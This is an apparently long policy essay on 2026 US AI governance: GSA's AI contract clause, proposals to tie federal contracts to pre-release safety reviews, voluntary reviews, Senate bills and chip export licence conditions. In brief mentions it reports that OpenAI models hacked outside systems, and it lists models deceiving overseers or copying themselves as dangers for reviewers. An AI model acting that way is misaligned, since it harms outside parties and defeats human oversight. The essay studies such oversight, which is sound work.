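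The harder problem was the information a system generates about its use. The procurement scholar Tillipman (2026) argues in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* that the familiar promise "we don't train on your data" covers less than most people assume. A vendor could keep that promise and still learn a great deal from which tasks officials abandon, or from a sudden burst of activity at one agency. The June draft let vendors keep technical records such as processing times, but only if these contained no "government usage context", a phrase GSA had not defined. Vendors would have decided for themselves, on their own systems, which records qualified, and nothing required them to write the decision down.

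Tillipman proposed asking whether a record exists because the government used the system, whether it reveals how the government works, and whether several records that are harmless on their own would reveal this together. GSA's final definition follows her test closely. The definition would probably exclude a count of all the words a model processed last month, but it might cover hourly counts for a single antitrust office, because a surge could show that the office was preparing a case.

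GSA also met some of the industry's concerns about ownership. Under the final definitions, a contractor's existing reference material and intellectual property do not become government data merely because the model draws on them. When the contract ends, however, the contractor must delete uploaded files, caches, backups and the weights of any model it has fine-tuned for the government, as Zava (2026) notes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*.

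Tillipman raised another question that a definition alone cannot answer. A vendor might study why officials abandon a form halfway through, fix it, and learn a general design lesson that would help its other customers. She suggested borrowing from the rules on organisational conflicts of interest, so that a vendor could use separate teams and dated records to show that it had reached the idea independently. After the final text came out, she praised the clearer definition but told FedScoop there was "still a lot of work to do in this area".

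### How the final clause works

The clause applies when the government buys an LLM, a chatbot, an AI agent or another product in which an LLM is a material feature, and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. It generally does not apply when a consulting firm uses a chatbot internally to draft a report for an agency, but it does apply when the firm delivers a chatbot for the agency's staff to use. The final clause also expressly covers document and productivity tools with LLM features. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the June draft exempted models embedded in common products such as word processors. BSA, a software trade association, had asked GSA to widen the exception for commercial products.

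The main contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes government data. A firm counts as a subcontractor only if it handles such data in connection with the contract. Suppose an integrator sells an agency a chatbot that sends each question to a frontier developer's servers. The developer handles the data, so the integrator must pass the clause on to it. If the integrator instead downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the model's publisher never sees the questions and appears to have no obligations under the clause. The integrator must then use documented checks to show its own compliance.

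GSA distinguished between fully open models, open-weight models and open-source components of larger systems. A fully open model comes with its architecture, weights, code and training data, while an open-weight model comes with its weights but not its training code or data. Contractors do not have to pass down the foreign-control requirements for fully open models or open-source components, but this exception does not cover open-weight models. Few well-known models are fully open, because developers rarely release their training data, which limits how many suppliers the exception will help. The distinction has some basis in security because outsiders can check a fully open model's training data for tampering, whereas weights alone are very hard to interpret.

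Several terms cover changes to the AI model. A contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to a replacement model for at least 30 days before it withdraws the old one, or 15 days for a minor version. It must also report any material change that makes answers significantly more biased, weakens safety guardrails or degrades performance, and must do so within seven days of identifying the change. Zava points out that the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the problem, so agencies may learn of it only after their staff have been using the worse version. When an outside developer retires a model, the contractor has five business days to pass on the developer's notice and need only make best efforts to arrange access to the successor.

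For agents and similar systems, the contractor must provide a summary of the steps the system recorded while producing an answer, such as the sources it retrieved. GSA sensibly acknowledges in the clause that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The government can also run its own automated tests on the product its staff use, and suspend use at any time. If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the system, up to 25 percent of the order's value.

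GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which changes the terms for a whole group of contracts before the agency amends its regulations. GSA's *RGO-2026-01* (2026), the memo to which the agency later added the clause, directs staff to follow deviation text in place of the published rule. Contracting officers could use the clause as soon as it came out, and may add it to existing contracts at their discretion. Formal rulemaking will follow, with another round of public comment, but GSA has not set a date. Until then, the clause remains in force unless GSA rescinds it. Class deviations let the agency respond quickly to a fast-changing market, but a later administrator could also use one to restore the March wording.

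### What companies and civil-liberties groups wanted changed

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft were particularly worried about responsibility for models made by someone else. Palantir, which sells data platforms that run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of such a model's behaviour. It urged GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the clause was incompatible with commercial practice and that the agency had no independent authority to make government-wide rules.

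A reseller chooses which models to offer, and the agency may have no contract with the developer. If the reseller were not responsible either, the agency would have nobody to hold to the terms. Palantir is right, however, that a reseller cannot see why another company's model gave a particular answer or guarantee its next one. GSA's final clause kept the main contractor responsible and required "best efforts" in vetting AI subcontractors. A contractor can meet that standard by checking carefully, even if the model later fails.

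Nvidia objected that the June draft put duties on open-model publishers who had no relationship with the government and could not comply, which would have shut their models out of federal contracts. Bruce Andrews, its chief external affairs officer, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, since customers need chips to run them, but its argument is sound because a publisher that never receives an agency's data cannot protect it. GSA largely adopted the principle when it tied flow-down to the handling of government data.

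Both companies and civil-liberties groups opposed the neutrality rules. ACT (2026), an association of app developers, feared that the rules would cover ordinary, good-faith decisions about training data, and asked for a defined period to fix a violation before the government could terminate a contract. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn criticised the principles in a joint letter.

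GSA removed the list of principles and the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead use reasonable efforts to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) takes its headline from the reaction of Tillipman, who said the change reflected how unworkable the requirement had been. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought the final version left less room for "political weaponization", though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

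That pressure could come through testing. The government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said she did not know exactly what that meant. She supported testing for bias but feared that officials might label content they disliked as ideological and refuse to work with the model's maker. The final text makes her concern more serious because it lets an official suspend a system without identifying any fault. The June draft let the government suspend a system until the contractor had satisfactorily addressed "performance issues", which implied that something had gone wrong.

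Both companies and their critics gained a good deal from these revisions. Officials dropped some demands that vendors could not have met, and tightened the protection of government data at the suggestion of an academic. CDT called the final text a significant improvement, while the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, said several areas could still keep companies out of the public sector. The softening of the clause is therefore weak evidence of regulatory capture.

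### What reaches the public

Almost everything the clause requires vendors to disclose goes to the government. Contractors must still provide, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", even though GSA has cut the principles from the text. The March draft limited such requests to existing commercial documents and barred the government from disclosing confidential ones "absent specific legal requirements". Such a promise also helps a company resist a Freedom of Information Act request, because the Act exempts confidential business information and courts consider whether the government offered confidentiality.

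The agency may also see little of this information, because contracting officers receive the testing methods only if they ask for them, and busy officials buying a chatbot for a benefits office may not know what to ask for. Civilian agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses under separate budget-office rules. These can show the public that an agency uses a model to draft letters, but not how often the model gets the facts wrong.

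The seven-day notice is the clearest case of a duty to the buyer that could also serve the public. If a developer finds that an update has made its model more willing to give dangerous medical advice, it must warn a federal agency that bought the model under the clause, but the clause does not require it to warn a hospital using the same commercial version. GSA could require contractors to publish these notices after, say, 30 days whenever the change also affects the version on general sale. The delay would give the developer time to fix the problem, and the published notice could leave out details that would help an attacker. Some developers might look less hard for problems, because the duty begins only when they identify one. The government's own tests would partly guard against that.

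GSA could also publish a summary of the results when it tests products that many agencies use. Under the March draft, the government would have owned its benchmarks and could have kept them secret, and it would not have had to share the results even with the vendor. Keeping the questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. Publishing the scores would reveal much less about the test, and would let schools, hospitals and state governments benefit from testing that taxpayers had funded. The vendor should get the chance to correct errors first, since a low score from a faulty test could drive away customers far beyond the government. GSA could add both requirements in the formal rulemaking.

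## The proposal to make contracts depend on safety review

The GSA clause mostly applies once officials are using a product. On 11 May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group known as ARI, proposed using federal contracts to influence what developers do before they release a model. The largest developers would have to pass a safety evaluation or lose their federal business. The administration chose voluntary reviews instead, and in September one senator blocked a bill that would have made reviews mandatory.

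### The May proposal

ARI's president, Brad Carson, set out the plan in a letter to President Trump, after reports that the White House meant to screen frontier models before release. Godoy (2026) reported in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* that officials were worried about Anthropic's Mythos, which could make complex cyberattacks quicker and easier. Carson argued that such models had become too important to national security to leave testing up to their developers.

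Under the contract condition, a developer must complete a pre-deployment evaluation based on methods from CAISI and its parent institute, NIST, and then receive "a greenlight for release". The clearance is much more demanding than the evaluation, because a developer could launch its model whatever the result if only the evaluation were required. Without clearance, it may have to choose between the launch and its federal customers.

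The plan covers developers that spent at least $100 million on computing power for frontier training in the previous 12 months, and frontier developers with at least $500 million in yearly AI revenue. Affiliated companies count as one, so a developer cannot avoid coverage by splitting up. Reviewers would look at cyberattack capabilities, which the administration already had in mind, and at help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Carson suggested that reviewers might later add other dangers, such as models that deceive their overseers or copy themselves.

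Entity-based regulation applies to a company because of its own characteristics, such as its spending. ARI drew on a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. The case for this approach is that a system's abilities no longer come from the underlying model alone, but also from computing power and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A model that falls below a technical threshold today might become dangerous in six months because someone has written better scaffolding for it. A company's spending is easier to measure, and officials can use it to identify the firms to watch before a model is finished.

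Carson also wanted developers to report on cyber and weapons risks under Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. This duty would not depend on having a contract. Trump would have found the request difficult to grant because he had already revoked similar requirements. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts that President Biden's 2023 order on AI imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, and that Trump revoked it on returning to office.

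Two of Carson's safeguards would limit the government's own conduct. Officials would keep a public catalogue of test methods and findings so that both agencies and the public could compare developers. It would leave out trade secrets and details that could help an attacker.

Reviewers would also have to step aside if their agency was in a lawsuit, contract dispute or enforcement action against the developer. The Pentagon was then fighting Anthropic in two courts, and without such a rule its officials could have helped judge the safety of a company they were trying to exclude. But the rule would be awkward to apply because the National Security Agency (NSA), which has much of the government's expertise in cyberattacks, is part of the Pentagon. If the rule covered the whole department, reviewers of Anthropic's models would lose that expertise. If it covered only the office directly in dispute,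 NSA staff could take part while still answering to Hegseth. The government could let the NSA run the tests and leave the decision on clearance to officials in another department.

### The August framework

Three months later, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a longer plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It relies on a new statute and includes neither the contract condition nor the reporting under the Defense Production Act.

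| | May letter | August framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Presidential action first, a statute later | A new statute |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers with $100 million in yearly training compute or $500 million in AI revenue | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have spent $100 million on training in the past year |
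| What officials examine | Models before public release | Models and safety practices, including models used only inside the company |
| Main sanction | Loss of federal contracts | Penalties under the statute, and emergency orders to halt or recall a model |
| What the public sees | Test methods and findings, with exceptions | Each developer's safety framework, and test results for released models |

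The two size tests would cover slightly different firms. A frontier developer with $600 million in AI revenue that spent $60 million on training last year would fall under the May proposal but not the August framework. So would one that spent $150 million on frontier training without any single model reaching 10²⁶ operations. ARI concedes that computing power is an imperfect proxy, because better methods let developers match today's best models with less of it. It wants the regulator to review the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on what a model can do.

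The August framework also limits officials more tightly than Carson's May letter, which did not specify who would grant clearance or how a developer could appeal. Officials could stop a dangerous model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A developer would still have to halt work while the adequacy of a safeguard was in dispute.

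Government examiners would do all the checking at first. Each developer would have a standing team of examiners, an arrangement modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Private verifiers could take over some of the work later if enough good ones emerged. Developers would pay the verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a fixed share of its revenue from any one developer. These rules are meant to stop verifiers from being lenient with a client they depend on.

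The group had good reason to look beyond contracts and release dates. Carson had noted in May that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, and that such incidents can happen whether or not a developer releases a model. A test required only before release comes too late for a system that the company has been using internally for months. By 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied organisations were asking the Senate for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. Their letter did not mention contracts.

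### The voluntary reviews

CAISI was already testing some models when Carson wrote. According to Godoy, it had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and, more recently, with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had announced the newer three on 5 May, and Carson took them as a sign that the industry no longer thought developers' discretion was enough. The five companies include most of the developers that a size test would probably cover, but not Meta, and voluntary agreements don't bind developers that haven't signed them.

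Trump nearly adopted a stronger policy that month. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his adviser David Sacks raised concerns. On 2 June he signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409. In the opening lines of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

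The order allows developers to give the government a covered model for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before its planned release, as the law firm King & Spalding explains in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The NSA runs classified benchmarks for this testing. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form" in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), but notes that it was this administration's first direct involvement in pre-deployment evaluation. Much of the rest of the order is about protecting the government's own systems against AI-enabled threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

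In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed at the White House to a framework setting out the details of the review. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish it, so the public does not know which models it covers or what thresholds apply. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to release it. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and enable regulatory capture. The secrecy does put small developers at a disadvantage, because they cannot plan a launch around thresholds they have not seen. Officials could publish the thresholds and procedures while keeping the test questions secret.

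It is also unclear how voluntary the reviews are in practice. In its August framework, ARI asserts that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", though it gives no examples. If so, developers are already waiting for something like the clearance Carson proposed, but without the public methods or the recusal rule. A company with large federal contracts would find it especially hard to refuse an informal request to delay a launch. A written condition would at least let developers know what they had to pass and let outsiders judge whether officials treated competitors alike.

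### The accord and the blocked bill

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Each promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

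The accord is broader than Order 14409 in one respect, because an auditor examining a company's controls can look beyond a single model's hacking skills. But the promised reports go to the company's own directors. A board committee that learns of a dangerous flaw may well act on it to protect the directors' reputations and the company's value. It may also decide that a delay would cost too much, and the public might never learn that the committee had the choice. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the companies had already taken or promised some of the measures.

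Events around the signing supported both views of self-policing. The day before, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. On the day of the signing, Basu recounts, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the agreement "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

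While the executives were at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to get his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act through the Senate by unanimous consent. That procedure fails if any senator objects, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas did (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz's objection does not show how the full Senate would have voted.

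Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. All of this would apply to frontier developers whether or not they sold anything to the government.

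Cruz said he shared the concern about safety but thought the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He preferred a role for "independent judges", wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state AI laws, and warned against legislating hastily. His worry about concentrated power deserves weight after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. A president who controlled the board could delay a company he disliked and approve one he favoured with little scrutiny. Court review of the board's decisions, similar to what ARI proposes for emergency orders, would reduce that risk while letting Congress keep mandatory testing.

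Warner's co-sponsor, Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of the share price. Some Republicans also wanted binding rules. Josh Hawley of Missouri called for mandatory testing before deployment, and Cruz was working on his own catastrophic-risk bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators had discussed a draft that would impose a duty of care, override state laws and let the government block unsafe models. In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a bill for independent audits and transparency reports (*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, Washington Examiner). It covers large frontier developers, so it too assigns obligations by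 size.

### Three hypothetical firms

The choice between a size test and a contractor test can be made concrete with three imaginary companies.

The first, a consumer firm, spends $400 million a year on training compute and sells a popular chatbot, but has no government customers. The second, a defence firm, spends the same amount and sells a similar chatbot, but also supplies the Pentagon. The third, a contractor with 40 employees, spends $3 million a year on computing power to adapt a freely downloadable model. An army laboratory uses the adapted model to plan virus experiments for vaccine research.

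| Who must undergo review | Consumer firm | Defence firm | Small contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any large developer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any federal contractor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Any firm that is large or a contractor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only a firm that is both large and a contractor | No | Yes | No |

If the two large firms each built a model that could give an amateur real help with a biological weapon, a binding size test would subject both models to review. A contractor test would cover only the defence firm's model, so the consumer firm could offer the same capability to millions of people without review.

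ARI's May proposal would use size to decide whose models need review, and the threat of losing contracts to make developers comply. It formally covers both large firms, but the consumer firm has no contracts to lose. Until Congress created the enforcement office that Carson also wanted, that firm's only binding duty would be to report under the Defense Production Act. For evaluation, the proposal would in practice work like the last row of the table.

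The threat might not sway the defence firm either. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was tiny compared with its revenue, and a developer might give up a contract of that size to launch a profitable model on time. Being publicly refused clearance could hurt the developer more, because it might alarm private customers, as Anthropic's exclusion did. That pressure comes as much from the publicity as from the contract, which is another reason to publish the findings.

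Any size test would miss the small contractor, although its model might be more useful to a bioterrorist than either chatbot. Fewer people can reach it, but one dishonest employee or a stolen copy could be enough to enable an attack. Reviewing every firm that is large or a contractor would cover all three, but it would also cover thousands of suppliers whose software summarises invoices or answers questions about parking permits. Evaluators would spend their time on harmless products, and small suppliers might leave the federal market.

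CAISI's capacity also limits how many firms the government can usefully cover. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that, under one plan for mandatory evaluations, developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind developers only when CAISI finished on time. But if a contract condition had no deadline, a developer could lose federal work merely because the evaluators were busy. The government could adopt the 45 days in Warner's bill as a limit. If CAISI had not finished by then, the developer could release the model without losing its contracts, and CAISI would have to disclose publicly that the evaluation was incomplete.

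### The objection about who buys a model

The main objection to using contracts this way, which the three firms illustrate, is that a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on who buys it. Instructions for making a pathogen are as dangerous in a consumer chatbot as in a military one, and arguably more so, because the military knows who its users are. On this view, the government should base safety duties on capability and apply them to every developer. Requiring more of contractors would burden the companies that agreed to work with the government and let others avoid testing by staying out of the federal market.

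Warner tried to write a capability test into an earlier bill, introduced in July. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A developer would have to give the NSA access to the model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The minimum fine would be $100,000 a day. King & Spalding points out that the developer would not need approval to release the model or have to fix the problems that testing revealed.

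The bill's definition fits the danger better than a spending threshold, but it is harder to apply. Someone has to test a model to learn whether it is dangerous enough to require testing, and the words "could be modified" might cover almost any capable model. Warner would have left the details to a new board of officials and outside experts. A spending threshold avoids the problem by first identifying the developers whose models officials should examine, and officials can then use capability to decide which of those models need safeguards or a delay. Spending is only a proxy for danger, but it is a better one than having a federal contract, because building the most capable models still takes a lot of money.

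Carson's reply to the objection is practical. He offered the contract condition to make reviews "immediately enforceable", and in the same letter asked for a permanent regime in statute. A president can direct agencies to change their contract terms without waiting for Congress, subject to legal limits covered in a later section. GSA took about seven months to move from its first public draft of an AI clause to a version its staff had to use. The Senate has been slower, and a single objection blocked Warner's attempt to speed it up.

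The reply is right about the speed of contracts but less complete on whether anyone would use them to require reviews. In May the obstacle was the White House, where Trump would not sign even the original draft of his own order. A president who doesn't want mandatory reviews can refuse to put them in contracts as easily as he can veto a bill, and a successor can remove them as quickly as they were added. The contract route is therefore most useful to a president who wants mandatory reviews and faces a divided Congress.

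Such a president would have to decide whether the condition covers only the version of a model that the government buys or every frontier model the developer releases. If it covered only the government's version, a developer could submit a cautious model for testing and sell a riskier one to the public, so the review would mainly protect the government. Carson's phrase "greenlight for release" suggests the wider reading, under which ordinary users of the defence firm's chatbot would benefit from the review too. The condition would still not cover the consumer firm, and only a law or some other general power could.

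The buyer does matter when the danger depends on how a model is used. The same model poses different risks when it plans experiments with viruses than when it drafts press releases, and the agency knows which use it is paying for. The army laboratory could require the small contractor to have its adapted model tested for biological risks before delivery and to protect the weights against theft. It could do this without setting a size threshold or imposing the same tests on a supplier of parking software.

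## Export licences for advanced chips and the conditions attached to them

American chip designers need export licences to sell their most powerful AI chips to China and many other countries, and successive administrations have attached different conditions to those licences. President Biden's officials wanted foreign buyers to secure their data centres, report on them and limit where they put their computing power. President Trump's officials kept some of those duties and also asked for a share of the sales revenue.

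### Why permission to export is a privilege

No company has a right to export a controlled chip. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports and lets the Commerce Department require licences, as GAO explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security grants or refuses these licences. Congress exempted the bureau's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. An exporter that loses a licence is therefore unlikely to win in court unless it can raise a constitutional claim.

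Permission to export can also be worth far more than a government contract. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies forecast that one new set of export rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. The lower figure is 220 times the maximum value of each prototype agreement the Pentagon signed in 2025.

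A chip designer could object that a licence only gives back a freedom the government took away. The objection has some force, and it suggests judging licence conditions by the reason for the restriction. The government restricts these chips mainly because a hostile military or intelligence service might use them, so a condition that reduces that danger is easy to justify. Conditions with another purpose, such as raising revenue, need their own justification.

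### The Diffusion Rule and validated end users

A validated end user is a foreign buyer that the bureau vets once, after which exporters can ship to it without a new licence for each order. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* extended this status to data centres in October 2024. The bureau then made the status central to the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*), issued in the last week of Biden's presidency. In *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the bargain as access to the best American models and chips for those willing to accept safety and security measures.

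The rule sorted countries into three groups. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries could buy chips for use in those countries with few restrictions, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Buyers in all other countries, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, faced limits on how much computing power they could import. A company could exceed those limits by becoming a validated end user.

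To get the status, a data-centre operator had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. It also had to screen its customers, report regularly on the chips it held and let American officials inspect the site. Companies based in the United States or an allied country that wanted approval to build around the world also faced location limits. They could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the allied group and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

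For an American cloud company with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips, this meant keeping at least 500,000 in the United States and placing at most 250,000 outside the allied group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country there, such as the UAE.

These duties directly addressed the reason for the controls. Chips are harder to smuggle out of a data centre that officials can inspect, and a government that keeps most of the computing power on its own territory does not have to rely on foreign promises. But the rule also imposed quotas on friendly countries, and buyers that resented the quotas could turn to Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

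On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, but did not repeal it. In February 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent the White House a new rule to replace parts of the Diffusion Rule with a more streamlined framework, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May GAO found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that the press release was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. BIS did not formally rescind the Diffusion Rule until November 2026, so for eighteen months companies had to plan around a rule that officials had said they would not enforce.

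### Gulf licences and the AI exports programme

Some of the duties reappeared in individual licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The department did not publish those requirements in detail, so outsiders cannot tell how closely they match the Diffusion Rule's. The percentage limits on location did not return, but the UAE had agreed in May 2025 to fund data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home.

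The UAE's access to AI chips improved again in July 2026. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE government and approved companies no longer need licences for AI chips and servers. The companies include G42 and its subsidiary Core42, along with Amazon, Apple and xAI. The Commerce Department justified the change by pointing to the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there, which the department valued at more than $1 trillion.

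Without a licence requirement, officials no longer have a licence to attach conditions to. They may have kept security duties as a condition of company approval, and the threat of losing approval could be enough to enforce them. But outsiders can't check this unless the department publishes what it requires of G42 or xAI.

Trump created the American AI exports programme by executive order in July 2025 to help American companies sell complete AI packages abroad. A group of companies usually offers each package, which combines chips, data-centre equipment, cloud services, AI models and applications. The order requires each package to include measures to secure the models, and requires the companies to obey existing export controls. In return, the government offers help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The order keeps the principle of security in return for access, but lacks the Diffusion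 Rule's location limits and inspections.

| | Diffusion Rule's validated end users | Gulf licences of 2025 | AI exports programme | China rule of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Detailed standard, with inspections | Required, but details unpublished | Each package must protect its models | Exporter describes the buyer's physical security |
| Reporting | Regular reports on chips | Required, but details unpublished | No special duty in the order | Exporter lists certain remote users when it applies |
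| Limit on location or volume | Shares of a company's total computing power | A chip quota for each buyer | None in the order | Half of US sales of the same chip |
| Payment to the government | None | None announced | None | None in the rule, but a separate 25% import duty |

### From 15 percent to 25 percent

In August 2025, in exchange for permission to export certain chips to China, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from those sales. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. The deal covered Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, which the companies had weakened to comply with earlier controls. In its quarterly report that month, Nvidia disclosed that officials expected the money but had not published any regulation that required it. The White House press secretary said the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details.

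In December Trump announced that the government would allow sales of more advanced chips, the H200 and AMD's MI325X, to China in exchange for a higher fee of 25 percent, as JD Supra recounts. The H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20 on the measure the government uses for export controls.

On $1 billion of sales, the August terms would give the government $150 million. The December terms would give it $250 million if it took 25 percent of what the Chinese customer paid. But the government chose to collect the money as an import duty, which customs officers normally base on the price at which goods enter the country. If Nvidia imported the chips at a declared value of $600 million and then sold them for $1 billion, the duty would be $150 million, the same as under the August terms. The December terms raise more only when the declared value is above 60 percent of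 the final price.

Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that on 14 January 2026 Trump signed a proclamation imposing a 25 percent duty on imports of certain advanced chips, in parallel with a new Commerce rule on exports to China. The Commerce rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), contains no payment term, but its benefits apply only to chips that are tested by a laboratory in the United States and then exported from there. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so each shipment has to enter the United States for testing, and Nvidia owes the duty on entry.

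### What the January 2026 rule requires

Before January, the bureau presumed it would refuse applications to export chips of this class to China. It now considers each application individually if the exporter meets a list of conditions, but it can still refuse an application that meets them all. The rule took effect on the day it was published, without prior public comment.

To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000. This is the number of operations it performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 scores about 15,800 and the MI325X about 20,900. The chip must also exchange data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials evidently set these limits to fit products that Trump had already decided to allow.

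A laboratory headquartered in the United States must test the chips to confirm that they perform as the exporter described. It may test a sample from each batch, and it may not own a stake in any party to the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release that the testing would verify "performance and security", but the rule requires laboratories to assess only technical capabilities and functions. The testing can catch an exporter that ships a faster chip than it declared. Unlike a pre-deployment evaluation, it does not examine what a customer might build with the chips.

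An exporter's shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half of its shipments to American customers for use in the United States, measured in total processing performance since the chip's launch. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it could send at most 500,000 to China and Macau. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.

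These certificates resemble the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chip designers offer their products to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the 2025 defence bill, but the final law left it out. A statute would have been much harder to reverse than the bureau's certificates, which a later official could remove without consulting anybody.

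The buyer cannot be a military or intelligence user, or let one use the chips over the internet. The exporter must obtain a description of how the buyer screens its customers, along with a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. If the buyer rents out computing power, it and its customers need the bureau's permission to share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone the licence doesn't cover.

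The customer conditions address the danger most directly but are the hardest to enforce. An American laboratory can measure a chip before it leaves, but after delivery the exporter depends on what a Chinese cloud company chooses to disclose, and that company answers to a government that may want the military to have the chips. The bureau promises to check the certificates "using any methods it deems appropriate" but does not specify any that would work inside a Chinese data centre.

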